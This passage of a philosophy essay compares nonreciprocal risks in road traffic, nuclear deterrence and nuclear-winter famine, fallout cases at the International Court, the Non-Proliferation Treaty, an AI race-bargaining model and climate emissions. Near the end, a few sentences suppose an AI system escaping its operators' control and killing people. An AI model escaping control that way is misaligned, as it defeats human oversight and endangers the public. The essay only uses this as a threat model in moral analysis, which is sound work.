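This approach avoids Hurd's puzzle about which risks are of the same kind, since any risk can enter the sum. But it requires a harder comparison, between a small chance of death and the convenience of having groceries delivered. Hansson calls his rule preliminary and does not explain how to measure a fair share. He does say that the system only has to override the right, not cancel it. So the woman who never drives may still be owed something, such as safe crossings or payment if a car hits her.

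### Which benefits count

The pedestrian benefits from ambulances, but that does not justify a stranger's Sunday drive, because a city could ban private cars and keep its ambulances, buses and delivery vans. To justify private driving to her, drivers need to show what it adds to her life. Keating accepts that emergency vehicles may impose unusually large, nonreciprocal risks because their journeys serve especially important ends, but that justification does not extend to a trip to the cinema.

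The same problem arises with speed. According to WHO's *Road traffic injuries* (2026), a pedestrian struck by the front of a car is 4.5 times as likely to die at 65 km/h as at 50. In a town with a limit of 65, the woman may well be better off than she would be with no traffic at all. But compared with a limit of 50, she gets her groceries only a few minutes sooner and faces much greater danger, while the drivers save most of the time. "Works to her advantage" therefore means little if the comparison is with a world without vehicles. Hansson's two-class society suggests that he saw this, and his condition of equity makes most sense as a comparison with other systems people could realistically adopt.

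Some traffic systems around the world seem to divide people roughly into his two classes. *Despite notable progress, WHO says road safety remains urgent global issue*, from the European Transport Safety Council, reports that low-income countries have 1% of the world's motor vehicles but three times the risk of road death of high-income countries. The vehicles that kill people are on local roads, so these figures do not show drivers in rich countries endangering pedestrians in poor ones. But where few households own a vehicle, most of the people at risk do not drive, and those who do are likely to be better off.

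It is also unclear how much of society counts as part of the system. A recluse who grows her own food and refuses medical treatment gains nothing from the roads, so if the system consists only of traffic, Hansson's rule gives her a veto over every car in the district. We could remove the veto by counting her other benefits from society, such as police protection from burglars. But then the owners of the polluting plant could also cite police protection to justify its emissions.

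Steigleder's *Risk and Rights* (2012) offers a way to handle the case of the recluse that does not depend on her benefiting. He holds that people have a right, within limits, to do things that put others at risk, and also a right not to face risks of relevant harm without sufficient reason. F-risks are those for which a general ban would too severely restrict the freedom of the people who impose them. W-risks are those for which a general permission would do too much damage to the well-being of the people exposed, so anyone who imposes one needs a sufficient reason. Careful driving at low speed seems to be an F-risk, in which case people may drive past the recluse even though she gets nothing out of it. This seems right for small risks. As a risk grows, the freedom to impose it carries less weight, and what the exposed person gets in return matters more.

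### Who pays when everyone was careful

Suppose a delivery van skids on ice that its careful driver could not have seen and breaks the woman's legs. Hansson's rule concerns whether the van may be on the road and does not directly settle whether the delivery company must pay her.

Enterprise liability makes a business pay for the accidents characteristic of its activity even if nobody was careless. In *The Idea of Fairness in the Law of Enterprise Liability*, Keating (1997) defends it on the ground that those who profit from a risk should bear the cost of the injuries it causes. For a dangerous product, that includes the manufacturers and distributors who profit from selling it. It also includes the buyers who profit from using it, who bear the cost through the product's price.

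Suppose a company delivers 10 million parcels a year, and its vans cause unavoidable accidents that cost €2 million. If the company has to pay for them, it adds 20 cents to the price of each parcel, so a woman who orders 50 parcels a year pays €10 more. If it does not have to pay, she saves the €10, but if a van hits her, she may have to bear €100,000 in hospital bills and lost wages by herself. Her enjoyment of the deliveries is a good reason for her to pay the €10 but a poor reason for leaving her with the €100,000. On Keating's view, then, her benefits help decide how much she contributes to the cost of accidents, but they do not cancel her claim if she is hurt.

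Fletcher had dismissed loss-spreading as a matter of distributive justice, which concerns people's shares of goods and burdens, and held that tort liability must depend on what people have done. Keating agrees that liability must depend on conduct but thinks enterprise liability meets that requirement. He draws on the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who observed in 1897 that tort law came from a time of isolated wrongs, while the courts of his day dealt mainly with accidents caused by railroads, factories and other familiar businesses. A business that plans thousands of journeys can be nearly sure that some will end in injury. It chooses the activity and takes the profit, which connects it to the victim in a way that wealth alone would not.

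The two theories therefore protect different people. According to Keating, Fletcher's argument supports only one form of enterprise liability, a manufacturer's liability to bystanders whom its product injures. Keating's argument also covers the customer, who has chosen to use the product and benefits from it. Judges seem to find this kind of reasoning attractive. Keating cites James Henderson's study of product liability opinions, in which judges appealed to fairness more than to efficiency, although they had more trouble explaining why fairness supported their decisions. The study shows that the idea is influential, but not that it is correct. In *Varieties of Consequentialism and Deontology in Theories of Tort Law* (2024), the British legal philosopher Adam Slavny expresses reservations about Keating's justification of strict liability.

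Keating's argument also depends on the enterprise being able to spread the cost of accidents across the people who benefit from the risk. Delivery companies can do this because the cost of each accident is small compared with their revenue. The cost of a catastrophe would be too large to spread in this way.

### Who could have avoided the accident

If Slavny's earlier criticism of Fletcher is right, reciprocity is not one of the foundations of liability. Slavny considers fairness, standing and causation as possible grounds for Fletcher's principle and finds none of them compelling. He then uses cases to argue that avoidability and the distribution of benefits override the principle.

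Hypothetical road accidents that support him are easy to construct. Suppose a woman is walking along an unlit lane at night with a reflective vest folded in her bag, and a driver travelling well below the speed limit hits her because he cannot see her in time. She posed no danger to him, so she has a claim under Fletcher's comparison. Yet she could have prevented the accident by taking five seconds to put on the vest, while he could have prevented it only by not driving. Fletcher's explanation of contributory negligence does not cover this case, because her carelessness endangered only herself.

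To see why the distribution of benefits matters, suppose a volunteer drives through a snowstorm to bring insulin to a housebound neighbour and, despite taking every care, skids into her porch. She imposed no risk on him, but it would still be strange for her to bill him for the damage, since he made the journey entirely for her sake.

These cases show that nonreciprocal risk alone does not settle who pays. To test whether it matters at all, we need a case in which the other two considerations are balanced. Suppose two neighbours share a weekly shopping trip. One drives, the other pays for the petrol, and they split the groceries. One morning the car slides on ice at the gate and injures the neighbour who does not drive, and neither could have prevented it. Only the driver put the other at risk, yet it seems fairer for them to share the medical costs than for the driver to pay everything,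 which favours Slavny's view.

But his conclusion is about who is liable to compensate. Even if reciprocity is a bad test of that, it can still weaken one speeding driver's complaint about another.

Avoidability usually strengthens the pedestrian's complaint, because drivers can reduce the danger more easily than she can. She has no vehicle around her and seldom wears protective clothing. Apart from simple precautions such as wearing a high-visibility vest, her main way to avoid the danger is to go out less, whereas drivers can slow down. WHO estimates that every 1% increase in average speed raises the risk of a fatal crash by 4%, so even a slight reduction in speed should save many lives.

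### Could each person accept the scheme in advance?

Contractualists hold that conduct is acceptable only if we could justify it to each affected person. Johann Frick's *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015) defends a version of this test that judges a person's complaint about a risk by her prospects before anyone knows who will be harmed. A grave harm that is very unlikely to happen to her then counts for much less than it would if it were certain.

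One of Hansson's examples shows how this differs from adding up harms and benefits. Gas is leaking in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who then has a 0.9 chance of dying, or release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.001 chance of dying. Sending the repairman means 0.9 expected deaths and releasing the gas means ten, so a manager who wants the fewest deaths would send him in. Hansson thinks a rational manager might refuse, out of fairness to the repairman. If we compare individual prospects, the repairman's complaint is far stronger than any neighbour's, so the test favours releasing the gas. That protects him from being sacrificed for the others, but about ten neighbours would be expected to die in his place.

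The main objection to the test is that it tolerates grave harm to a few people for the sake of small benefits to many. Suppose a town of 100,000 opens a fast route for delivery vans. Every resident saves an hour a week, and one resident a year dies who would otherwise have lived. It seems reasonable to accept a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000 in exchange for 52 hours, so every resident, including the woman who never drives, could accept the scheme. Yet if the town had known in January who would die, no amount of saved time would have justified opening the route. The objector thinks that not knowing the victim's name should not make so much difference when the town knew there would be a victim. Similarly, Hansson finds it hard to defend how much more societies spend on rescuing known individuals than on preventing the same number of anonymous deaths, since the suffering seems to be the same.

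Accepting the objection in full would mean judging every activity by its unluckiest participant. That would forbid even visits to friends, since someone dies on the way to one every year. But the objection does show that equal average risk is not enough. About half of the pedestrians who died in the EU in 2023 were 65 or older, according to NTUA's summary. An 80-year-old who walks to the shops may face much more danger from the vans than the average resident does, while ordering fewer parcels. The town has to justify the route to her by the risks and benefits she can expect herself.

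Even if a scheme passes, the family of the person who dies may still be owed compensation. Alm (2008) argues in *Contractualism, Reciprocity, Compensation* that the kind of contractualism T. M. Scanlon developed cannot adequately account for the duty to compensate people for harm. If Alm is right, that duty has to be based on Keating's principle.

Hansson also has doubts about consent. If we require people's actual consent, everyone can veto everyone else's car or coal fire, and the result is what he calls "a society of stalemates". If we ask instead what people would agree to, cautious and adventurous people would choose different rules. Frick's test avoids the veto, because an objection fails if every alternative would give someone else a stronger one. But people would still disagree about how much a small chance of death should count.

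When reasonable people disagree about how much risk to allow, it matters who decides. Keating notes that drivers need a common traffic code because they cannot keep one another safe by being careful independently. Moral principle requires some such code but does not settle every detail, such as which side to drive on. Someone must also choose between a speed limit of 50 and one of 65, and drivers have an interest in the higher one. A woman who never drives but votes in the town has some influence over that choice. A pedestrian across the municipal border may have none, even though the same vans pass her door, and the town's careful debate about the limit does little to make up for that.

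Road traffic deaths are spread over time, while a catastrophe's deaths come all at once, and this difference affects all these arguments. In a town of 100,000, a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000 per person usually means about one death a year, and the survivors keep the benefits of traffic. If the same individual risk came from a single event that would kill everyone, most years would pass without a death, but once the event happened nobody would be left to benefit. In his discussion of expected utility, Hansson similarly observes that the effects of a nuclear war cannot average out over many decisions.

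### Five points for comparing the cases

The degree and kind of a risk determine whether it is reciprocal, and so whether the victim's own conduct weakens her complaint. If her conduct does not weaken it, the other three points help determine whether the activity can be justified to her and on what terms. These points cannot be combined into a single score, because a large benefit may justify a risk without excusing a failure to reduce it.

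| Point | What to ask | The woman who never drives |
|---|---|---|
| Degree | How much risk does each party impose on the other? | She faces far more than she imposes |
| Kind | Do the risks threaten comparable harm? | Drivers can kill her, but she can seldom do more than dent a car |
| Benefit | What does she gain from this particular risk, and is it a fair share? | A good deal from ambulances and deliveries, little from private or faster driving |
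| Avoidability | Who could reduce the danger at the lowest cost? | Usually the drivers, by slowing down |
| A say in the rules | Can she influence how much risk others may impose? | Yes, if she votes where the limits are set |

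## Nuclear weapons: two armed rivals and the states without them

Nuclear war is the closest precedent for a catastrophe that two states could bring on everyone. During the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other, as the United States and Russia still can, so the two sides endanger each other about equally. Countries without nuclear weapons pose no such danger to either side, but a large nuclear war might starve most of these countries' people.

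### The two governments

Nuclear deterrence requires each side to keep enough weapons to retaliate even after a surprise attack, so that neither gains by attacking first. For much of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union imposed risks of the same kind and roughly the same size on each other. On Fletcher's comparison, a Soviet leader had no complaint about American missiles as such, because he was aiming his own at American cities.

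Either government could still complain if the other added to the danger through carelessness, just as one pilot can complain of another's reckless flying. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles that did not exist, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had to judge for himself that the alarm was false. The Americans were poorly placed to object, because in November 1979 their own system had reported a massive Soviet attack after exercise data got into a live computer.

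For decades the two governments kept raising the danger to each other, and as with the stunt pilots, neither gained a claim against the other.

### The civilians each side threatens

A government and its people are different parties, as the American theologian Paul Ramsey illustrated in the 1960s. He imagined a city that prevented every traffic death over a holiday weekend by tying a baby to the front bumper of each car. Drivers would take extraordinary care, and perhaps no baby would be hurt. Although the drivers might have no complaint against one another, since they all carried the same burden, the babies would have a complaint because they were not driving.

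In 1985 the philosopher Steven Lee developed the comparison between deterrence and hostage-holding. A hostage-taker threatens an innocent person, without her consent, to control somebody else. The United States likewise threatened the people of Leningrad to control the Soviet leadership. If two gangs hold each other's children at gunpoint, neither gang can fairly condemn the other, but the children's complaint is no weaker. A child in Leningrad posed no danger to anyone in Chicago, so the American threat was as nonreciprocal for her as the plane is for the homeowner.

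A critic might answer that citizens share responsibility for their government's threats, since they pay for the missiles and may vote for the people who control them. This weakens the complaint of some adults, but not that of children. It also implies, oddly, that Soviet adults, who could not vote their leaders out, had a stronger complaint against Washington than American adults had against Moscow.

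Michael Walzer pointed out in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that deterrence doesn't confine anyone. People under threat go to work and raise families much as usual, which makes them unusual hostages. But confinement is only part of the wrong in taking hostages. In *Deterrence and Deontology* (1985), McMahan counts people who suffer psychologically from being held hostage among the present victims of deterrence, but he regards the people who would die if the policy failed as its primary victims. Their complaint is about the risk, so they have it whether or not they feel afraid.

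McMahan was criticizing a more familiar argument against deterrence, which has three premises. Using nuclear weapons would be wrong, it is wrong to intend even conditionally to do something wrong, and deterrence works only if leaders conditionally intend to use the weapons. Some philosophers explained the second premise by saying that such intentions corrupt the people who form them. McMahan found it bizarre to object to a nuclear arsenal on the ground that it was bad for President Reagan. He also rejected the idea that leaders might be bluffing, since there was no evidence that they were.

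Kavka's *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* disputes the second step. Kavka describes situations in which an agent can prevent a great wrong only by sincerely intending to harm innocent people in retaliation. He thinks forming the intention may then be right, although acting on it would be wrong. He expects such situations to be rare, because a bluff would usually be enough, but allows that nuclear deterrence may be one of them if strategists are right that only a real intention deters. His argument concerns whether the threat is permissible overall. A permissible threat can still leave the people under it with a complaint, as with the explosives in the shed.

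The most promising defence of deterrence appeals to what those people gain. Suppose that without nuclear weapons there would be a 2% chance each year of a war between the great powers, and that such a war would kill one in 50 of their citizens. Each citizen's yearly risk of death is then 0.04%. If a nuclear war would kill half of them, mutual deterrence makes a citizen safer only if it cuts the yearly chance of war below 0.08%, or 1 in 1,250. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. If deterrence did make a child in Leningrad safer, she would have reason to accept the whole arrangement, including the missiles aimed at her. She would then have the kind of justification Hansson asks for, because it would rest on her own advantage rather than on the balance between the two governments.

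The same calculation gives a different result for someone in a country that the conventional war would never have reached, because she gains nothing if deterrence prevents that war and may starve if deterrence fails.

One reform would meet the hostage objection without removing this danger. Sagan (2023) proposes in *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence* that the United States target an adversary's military forces and senior leaders and stop deterring by threatening mass civilian deaths. The United States would then no longer use civilians to control their government, although many would die if it struck targets near cities. People in third countries are in the position of the homeowner under the flight path. They are in danger, but they are not hostages even now, because nobody threatens them to influence anyone. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin observes in *Nuclear Intentions* that even on a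 very broad view of collective responsibility, people in other countries who suffer from fallout or a changed climate must count as noncombatants.

### Famine in countries that nobody attacked

If fires in burning cities carry enough soot into the stratosphere, above the rain that would wash it out, the soot can block sunlight for years. Scientists named the resulting cold "nuclear winter" in the 1980s.

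In 2022 a team of climate, crop and fishery modellers estimated how many people would starve after a nuclear war. They put six amounts of soot into a climate model and used the resulting temperature, rainfall and sunlight to calculate harvests of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat and catches of ocean fish. They used these to work out each country's food supply in the second year after the war, assuming that stored food had run out, international food trade had stopped, and people ate half of the grain normally fed to livestock. They estimated how many people would get no food if each country gave as many of its people as possible a survival ration of 1,911 kilocalories a day.

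| War | Weapons | Soot, million tonnes | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, smallest case | 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, largest case | 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States, its allies and Russia | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The last case includes attacks on the United States, Russia, China, Japan, Germany, France and the United Kingdom, which together had about 2.1 billion people in 2010, the year of the model's population figures. Even if all of those people starved, more than 3 billion of the dead would be elsewhere. By the same reasoning, the largest war between India and Pakistan would starve over a billion people outside those two countries. Leaving aside destruction from the bombs themselves, that war would reduce India's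 food supply by 18% and China's by 82%. China would lose more because cooling does more damage to farming at higher latitudes.

The assumption about trade matters a great deal, particularly for the smallest war, because in this model ending the food trade would leave about 5% of the world's people, some 350 million, without enough domestic food even if there were no war. Rivers, Hinge and colleagues (2024), in *Food system adaptation and maintaining trade could mitigate global famine*, modelled the largest soot case again and also found that it leads to global famine if trade stops and nobody adapts. But if countries kept trading and quickly scaled up foods that need little sunlight, such as seaweed and protein grown from methane, there might be enough for everyone. Continued trade is a hopeful assumption, since Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025), in *Food Trade Disruption After Global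 Catastrophes*, found that many countries would lose 50% to 100% of their food imports after a severe loss of sunlight. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, in *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War*, warns that even a limited exchange could bring down water, power and financial systems far from any explosion.

Scientists also disagree about the soot. Ross (2025) writes in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that researchers at universities and civilian agencies mostly expect severe cooling, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons mostly do not. He thinks institutional interests help explain the split, though he accepts that the critics have identified real uncertainties. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) gives no new death toll. Its committee found that uncertainty accumulates at every step from the choice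 of targets to the harvest. The committee also proposed 2,000 warheads as a baseline for a large war, fewer than half the number in the 2022 model.

Some later work agrees with the original estimates. PreventionWeb's *Simulating the unthinkable* reports a Penn State study in which maize production fell by 7% in the scenario with the least soot and 80% in the one with the most. This is weaker confirmation than it seems because many of the studies in this field rely on the same climate simulations, as Jehn (2026) points out in *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*. Brian Toon, an atmospheric scientist who has worked on nuclear winter since the 1980s, says in the notice for a Stanford lecture, CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), that estimates of the dead range from nobody to everybody. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

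States without nuclear weapons can still have grounds for complaint despite this uncertainty. Someone who gives the 5.3 billion figure only a one-in-ten chance of being right, and otherwise expects no famine, should still expect more than 500 million famine deaths from such a war, which is more than the bombs would kill. The armed states could reply, based on the research on adaptation, that other countries could protect themselves by preparing. But preparation costs money, and having to pay for seaweed farms to protect against someone else's war would be a further ground for complaint.

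### Fallout and the courts

Nuclear weapons have already harmed people in countries that had none. On 1 March 1954, in a test called Castle Bravo, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, which it administered on behalf of the United Nations. The yield was 15 megatons, about two and a half times what the designers had predicted. Radioactive ash fell on the people of Rongelap Atoll, and the United States did not evacuate them until two days later. Ash also fell on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, whose radio operator died that September.

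The United States paid Japan $2 million but did not accept legal liability. It provided $150 million for the Marshall Islands under a settlement that took effect in 1986, and a tribunal created under the settlement later awarded more than $2 billion. The islanders' case is as clear as the homeowner's, since they could do nothing comparable to the United States. Yet most of the award remains unpaid, even though the United States is rich and the harm was to a few atolls.

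In 1973 Australia and New Zealand brought cases against France at the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states, to stop its atmospheric tests in the South Pacific. Australia argued that fallout on its territory violated its sovereignty, including its right to decide whether its people should be exposed to radiation from another country's tests. New Zealand made a similar claim. France held that the fallout was too slight to be dangerous and refused to appear. In June 1973 the Court ordered France, as an interim measure, to avoid tests that deposited fallout on either country. France continued testing later that year and in 1974.

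In December 1974 the Court ruled by nine votes to six that it had nothing left to decide. French leaders had publicly announced that their atmospheric tests were ending, and the Court held that these statements bound France. Australia and New Zealand got most of what they wanted, but the Court did not rule on whether a state has a right not to receive another state's fallout. When France prepared a new series of underground tests in 1995, New Zealand went back to the Court, which refused to reopen the case because it had concerned only atmospheric tests.

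France might have pointed out that Australia had hosted British nuclear tests in the 1950s. On Fletcher's comparison, this would have been a poor defence because those tests posed no significant danger to France. It might have been a better defence against an Australian complaint about testing in general.

In April 2014 the Marshall Islands filed applications at the International Court of Justice against all nine nuclear-armed states, alleging that they had failed in their duty to negotiate nuclear disarmament in good faith. It did not seek compensation for the Castle Bravo test. Only the cases against the United Kingdom, India and Pakistan went ahead, because the other six states had not accepted the Court's compulsory jurisdiction and did not consent to the proceedings.

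The Court dismissed all three cases in October 2016 without considering whether the three governments had breached the duty. It held that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed, because they could not have known that it opposed their conduct in particular. The Marshall Islands had said at a conference two months before filing that nuclear-armed states were failing to meet their obligations, but the Court found the statement too general. The votes were nine to seven in the Indian and Pakistani cases. In the British case the judges split eight to eight, and the president's casting vote decided it.

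A state can have a good complaint but no court that will hear it. The two sets of cases also suggest that it is easier to bring a complaint about particular explosions than about a standing risk. Australia could cite fallout on its territory, while the Marshall Islands had to show that three governments were not negotiating enough.

### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The main attempt to settle such complaints is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature in 1968. It recognizes five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China. The other parties promise never to acquire the weapons.

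*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) recounts how the terms of the Non-Proliferation Treaty developed. By the end of 1966 the two superpowers had agreed to ban transfers of weapons technology. Many other governments objected to a permanent division between states with the weapons and states without them, and some of these governments could have built a bomb within a few years. From 1967 the superpowers revised the draft. In Article IV of the treaty, the parties promise the fullest possible exchange of civilian nuclear technology, and in Article VI they all commit to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

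The states without weapons were therefore to get three things in return for their promise: neighbours that also stayed unarmed, help with nuclear power, and an eventual end to the danger from existing arsenals. The first is valuable and has largely happened. Around 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, according to Stafford and Trager, but only nine have done so.

The evidence on sharing civilian nuclear technology is mixed. Stafford and Trager cite studies suggesting that countries receiving nuclear assistance are more likely to seek weapons, though one of these studies also found that joining the treaty makes a weapons programme less likely. The historian Dane Swango disputes that the treaty ever traded civilian technology for a promise to give up nuclear weapons, since the United States did not commit itself to helping members and shared technology with some non-members. Stafford and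 Trager reply that the promise of assistance was still essential to persuading the states that had to give up nuclear weapons.

Even if the trade was real, a reactor does nothing to justify the risk of famine, just as police protection does nothing to justify the danger from a polluting plant whose owners cite it. Only the disarmament pledge addresses the danger itself. The armed states can claim some progress, since the world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000. But the most destructive war in the 2022 model used 4,400, so a country such as Brazil may be exposed to much the same famine as before. Ross notes that almost all the nuclear-armed states are now modernizing or enlarging their arsenals.

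In July 2017, 122 states voted at a United Nations conference to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans possessing, using or threatening to use the weapons. Ross reports that the prospect of severe climatic disruption was an important part of the case for it. These states had concluded, in effect, that the older bargain had not been kept. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, so the treaty does not bind them. It has put a complaint on record but has not removed any warheads. It also commits its members to helping victims of nuclear use and testing, so countries that did not cause the damage bear part of the cost of repairing it.

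### A technology-sharing bargain for AI

Stafford and Trager model a bargain of this kind for AI. Two states, a leader and a laggard, accumulate knowledge over many periods. In each period a state can do research, which lowers its payoff by 1. Research may produce a discovery, and it may also cause a failure, such as an accident, that harms both states. Each discovery has a fixed chance, θ, of being "transformative AI". The state that reaches it first gains τ in every later period, and the other loses κ.

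Under the bargain, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one piece of older knowledge, so the gap between them stays the same. If either breaks the bargain, both return to ordinary competition. The leader is sure of reaching transformative AI first, the laggard gets useful technology without paying for research, and both face fewer failures because only one of them is experimenting.

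In one worked example, each state's research causes both states an expected loss of 0.25 per period from failures. Each state therefore loses 0.5 if both do research and 0.25 under the deal. With τ at 1 and κ at 4, the deal works only if the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. If it is one behind, it would rather try to overtake. If it is three or more behind, the leader has too little to fear from it and stops sharing. When Stafford and Trager reduce κ to 1, the deal fails whatever the gap, because the leader no longer minds racing enough to share in order to avoid it.

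Sharing technology can persuade a laggard to stop racing when offering cash would fail. If the leader pays cash, the gap keeps growing until the laggard is no longer a threat and the payments stop. A laggard that foresees this will not agree to stop. Sharing technology avoids this problem by keeping the laggard close enough to resume the race. For some parameter values, the bargain holds even if one side cannot check whether the other is cheating.

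This solution is weak here because it rewards states for being able to race. The model leaves out any country that suffers from every failure but could never do the research. Such a country would benefit from having one experimenter instead of two, but the leader has no reason to share anything with it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered such countries more, since it promised civilian technology to every member, including those with no prospect of a bomb. The model also has no counterpart to the treaty's disarmament pledge. Stafford and Trager set aside any limits on what the winner may do with transformative AI, and the states without it would care about those limits most.

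### States under another's umbrella

Japan, South Korea, Germany and several dozen other countries have no nuclear weapons but rely on an American promise to defend them, with nuclear weapons if necessary. Strategists call this a nuclear umbrella. Germany, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands also host American nuclear bombs and train their own pilots to deliver them.

If Germany objects to the nuclear danger it faces from Russia, that danger is partly reciprocal, because German aircraft could carry nuclear bombs to Russian targets. But the United States controls those bombs and must authorize their use, so Germany's share of the danger to Russia is smaller than the American one. Germany also takes on extra risk by hosting the bombs. It has little to complain of against the United States as long as it wants American protection and could decline it.

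A country such as Brazil, which has no nuclear umbrella, can complain to Germany as well as to Washington and Moscow. Germany helps to sustain a threat that could starve Brazilians, and it enjoys protection that they lack. Germany can answer that relying on the umbrella is one reason it has never built its own bomb, and Stafford and Trager count such guarantees among the causes of restraint. That reply is fair if the realistic alternative is a German arsenal, but less convincing if Germany could have pressed for smaller arsenals while keeping the alliance. A state in Germany's position has a weaker complaint against the armed powers and owes something to the states outside the arrangement.

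### Threats and accidents

Nuclear weapons endanger people mainly because governments threaten to use them to deter rivals. Accidental AI catastrophes, such as a system escaping its operators' control, serve no such purpose. The possibility that an American company might lose control of a model does not restrain China or make hostages of Chinese civilians. The objection that deterrence holds civilians hostage therefore does not apply to accidental AI risk. The best defence of deterrence does not apply either, because no developer can tell the people it endangers that the chance of an accident keeps the peace. The parallel is closer for AI that a government builds as a weapon or uses to threaten a rival's arsenal.

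Stafford and Trager observe that a state already able to destroy its enemy gains little from more nuclear weapons, whereas more capable AI keeps bringing new advantages. Rough equality between rivals could in principle end a nuclear build-up, but it may only intensify an AI race.

Sharing the safe part of the technology is also harder with AI. Power reactors mostly run on uranium enriched to about 5%, bombs typically use about 90%, and inspectors can measure the difference. A general-purpose model has no such dividing line, because the same training that makes it useful to a chemist may make it useful to a poisoner. But AI offers other countries far more than warheads did, for example in medicine and education, so its developers can give a better answer when those countries ask what they gain from the risk.

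Nuclear weapons and AI also differ in how they endanger the state that builds them. An American warhead in its silo endangers Americans mostly because of how Russia might respond to it, and a government that disarmed alone might leave its people less safe. An AI system that escapes control can kill citizens of the state that built it without any action by a rival. A state that develops AI more carefully therefore reduces the danger its systems pose to its own people, even if its rival does nothing.

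## Greenhouse gas emissions: when every state contributes something

Every state emits greenhouse gases and suffers from the warming, so a large emitter can answer any complaint by pointing out that the complaining state emits too. The homeowner under the flight path and Brazil can't be answered this way, because the homeowner imposes no risk on the pilots and Brazil poses no nuclear danger to Washington or Moscow. The Pacific island state of Vanuatu is a good test of the large emitter's answer because it emits very little but faces rising seas and severe cyclones. It led the campaign to put the question of responsibility before the International Court of Justice.

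### China, the United States and Vanuatu

*GHG emissions of all world countries* (Crippa, Guizzardi and colleagues, 2025) estimates each country's greenhouse gas emissions in 2024. It converts every gas into the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect, and excludes emissions from land use, such as deforestation.

| | Million tonnes | Share of world total | Tonnes per person |
|---|---|---|---|
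| China | 15,536 | 29% | 10.8 |
| United States | 5,913 | 11% | 17.3 |
| Vanuatu | 0.632 | 0.001% | 2.0 |

At these rates, the United States emits Vanuatu's yearly total in 56 minutes and China in 21. The shares hardly changed in 2025, when China emitted 29.5% and the United States 11.1% (Argus Media, *Global GHG emissions reached fresh high in 2025*, 2026). The world average that year was 6.6 tonnes per person (Schulz and Bozesan, *The 2025 emissions data*, 2026). For carbon dioxide from fossil fuels alone, CSIRO's *Global carbon dioxide emissions* (2026) attributes 32% to China and 13% to the United States. EDGAR's *2025 report* (2025), which rounds to two decimal places, lists Vanuatu's share of fossil carbon dioxide as 0.00%.

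Vanuatu is still a net emitter of greenhouse gases. Its land absorbed more carbon dioxide in 2025 than the rest of the country released, but its methane and nitrous oxide emissions more than offset the difference, according to Climate Change Tracker.

States' relative emissions also change over time. Crippa and colleagues estimate that the average person in China and the average person in Vanuatu each emitted 3.2 tonnes in 1990. China's figure has since more than tripled, while Vanuatu's has fallen by over a third. The average person in the United States already emitted 24.6 tonnes in 1990, and much of what the country emitted then is still warming the planet.

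The United States emits about 9,400 times as much greenhouse gas as Vanuatu in total, but only about nine times as much per person. The choice between these ratios matters a great deal for reciprocity, and a hypothetical example helps to settle it. Suppose climate change costs every person in the world $300 a year, and each state is responsible for a share of that cost equal to its share of 2024 emissions.

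- Vanuatu's 318,000 people lose $95 million. The American share of that is $10.6 million.
- The 341 million people of the United States lose $102 billion. Vanuatu's share of that is $1.2 million.

The United States therefore does nine times as much harm to Vanuatu as Vanuatu does to the United States. The larger ratio compares the harm the United States does to one person in Vanuatu with the harm Vanuatu does to one American, so most of it reflects the size of the American population. It would also shrink if the United States broke up into 50 countries, even though this would make nobody in Vanuatu safer. Nine to one is the fairer figure, but it is probably too low, because a metre of sea-level rise threatens a larger part of life in Vanuatu than in the United States.

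By the same method, the two largest emitters harm each other on a similar scale. China's share of American losses is $30 billion, and the American share of China's losses is 1.6 times that, at $48 billion. China emits 2.6 times as much as the United States, but it also has four times as many people to be harmed. These ratios are small enough, and point in opposite directions, so the risk between the two countries can be called roughly reciprocal.

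### When a contribution is too small to count

Fletcher's test gives the victim a full claim or none, depending on whether the risks the parties impose on each other are roughly equal. This works for pilots and homeowners, but with emissions the ratio between these risks varies continuously from one to one upwards. Any cut-off would be arbitrary, because it would give a full claim to a state just above it and none to a state just below.

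It seems better to let a return risk reduce a claim in proportion. If state j complains about state i, the part of the complaint that survives is

1 − r(j→i) / r(i→j),

or nothing if j imposes as much as i or more. In the example, Vanuatu's complaint against the United States shrinks by 1.2/10.6, or about 11%. China's complaint against the United States shrinks by 62%, and the American complaint against China disappears. American tort law made a similar change in the twentieth century, when most states stopped barring careless victims from recovering damages and began to reduce their damages according to their share of the fault.

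A large emitter can therefore partly defend itself by pointing out that every state emits greenhouse gases. This defence considerably weakens a complaint from another large emitter but does very little to weaken one from Vanuatu.

The climate would be no different without Vanuatu's emissions, but that alone doesn't show they are too small to count. An American city with as many people as Vanuatu emits about 5.5 million tonnes a year, or 0.01% of the world total, and the climate would be almost the same without those emissions too. If that were reason enough to ignore emissions, the whole United States could be excused one city at a time, just as every driver could say that his own share of the danger to pedestrians is negligible.

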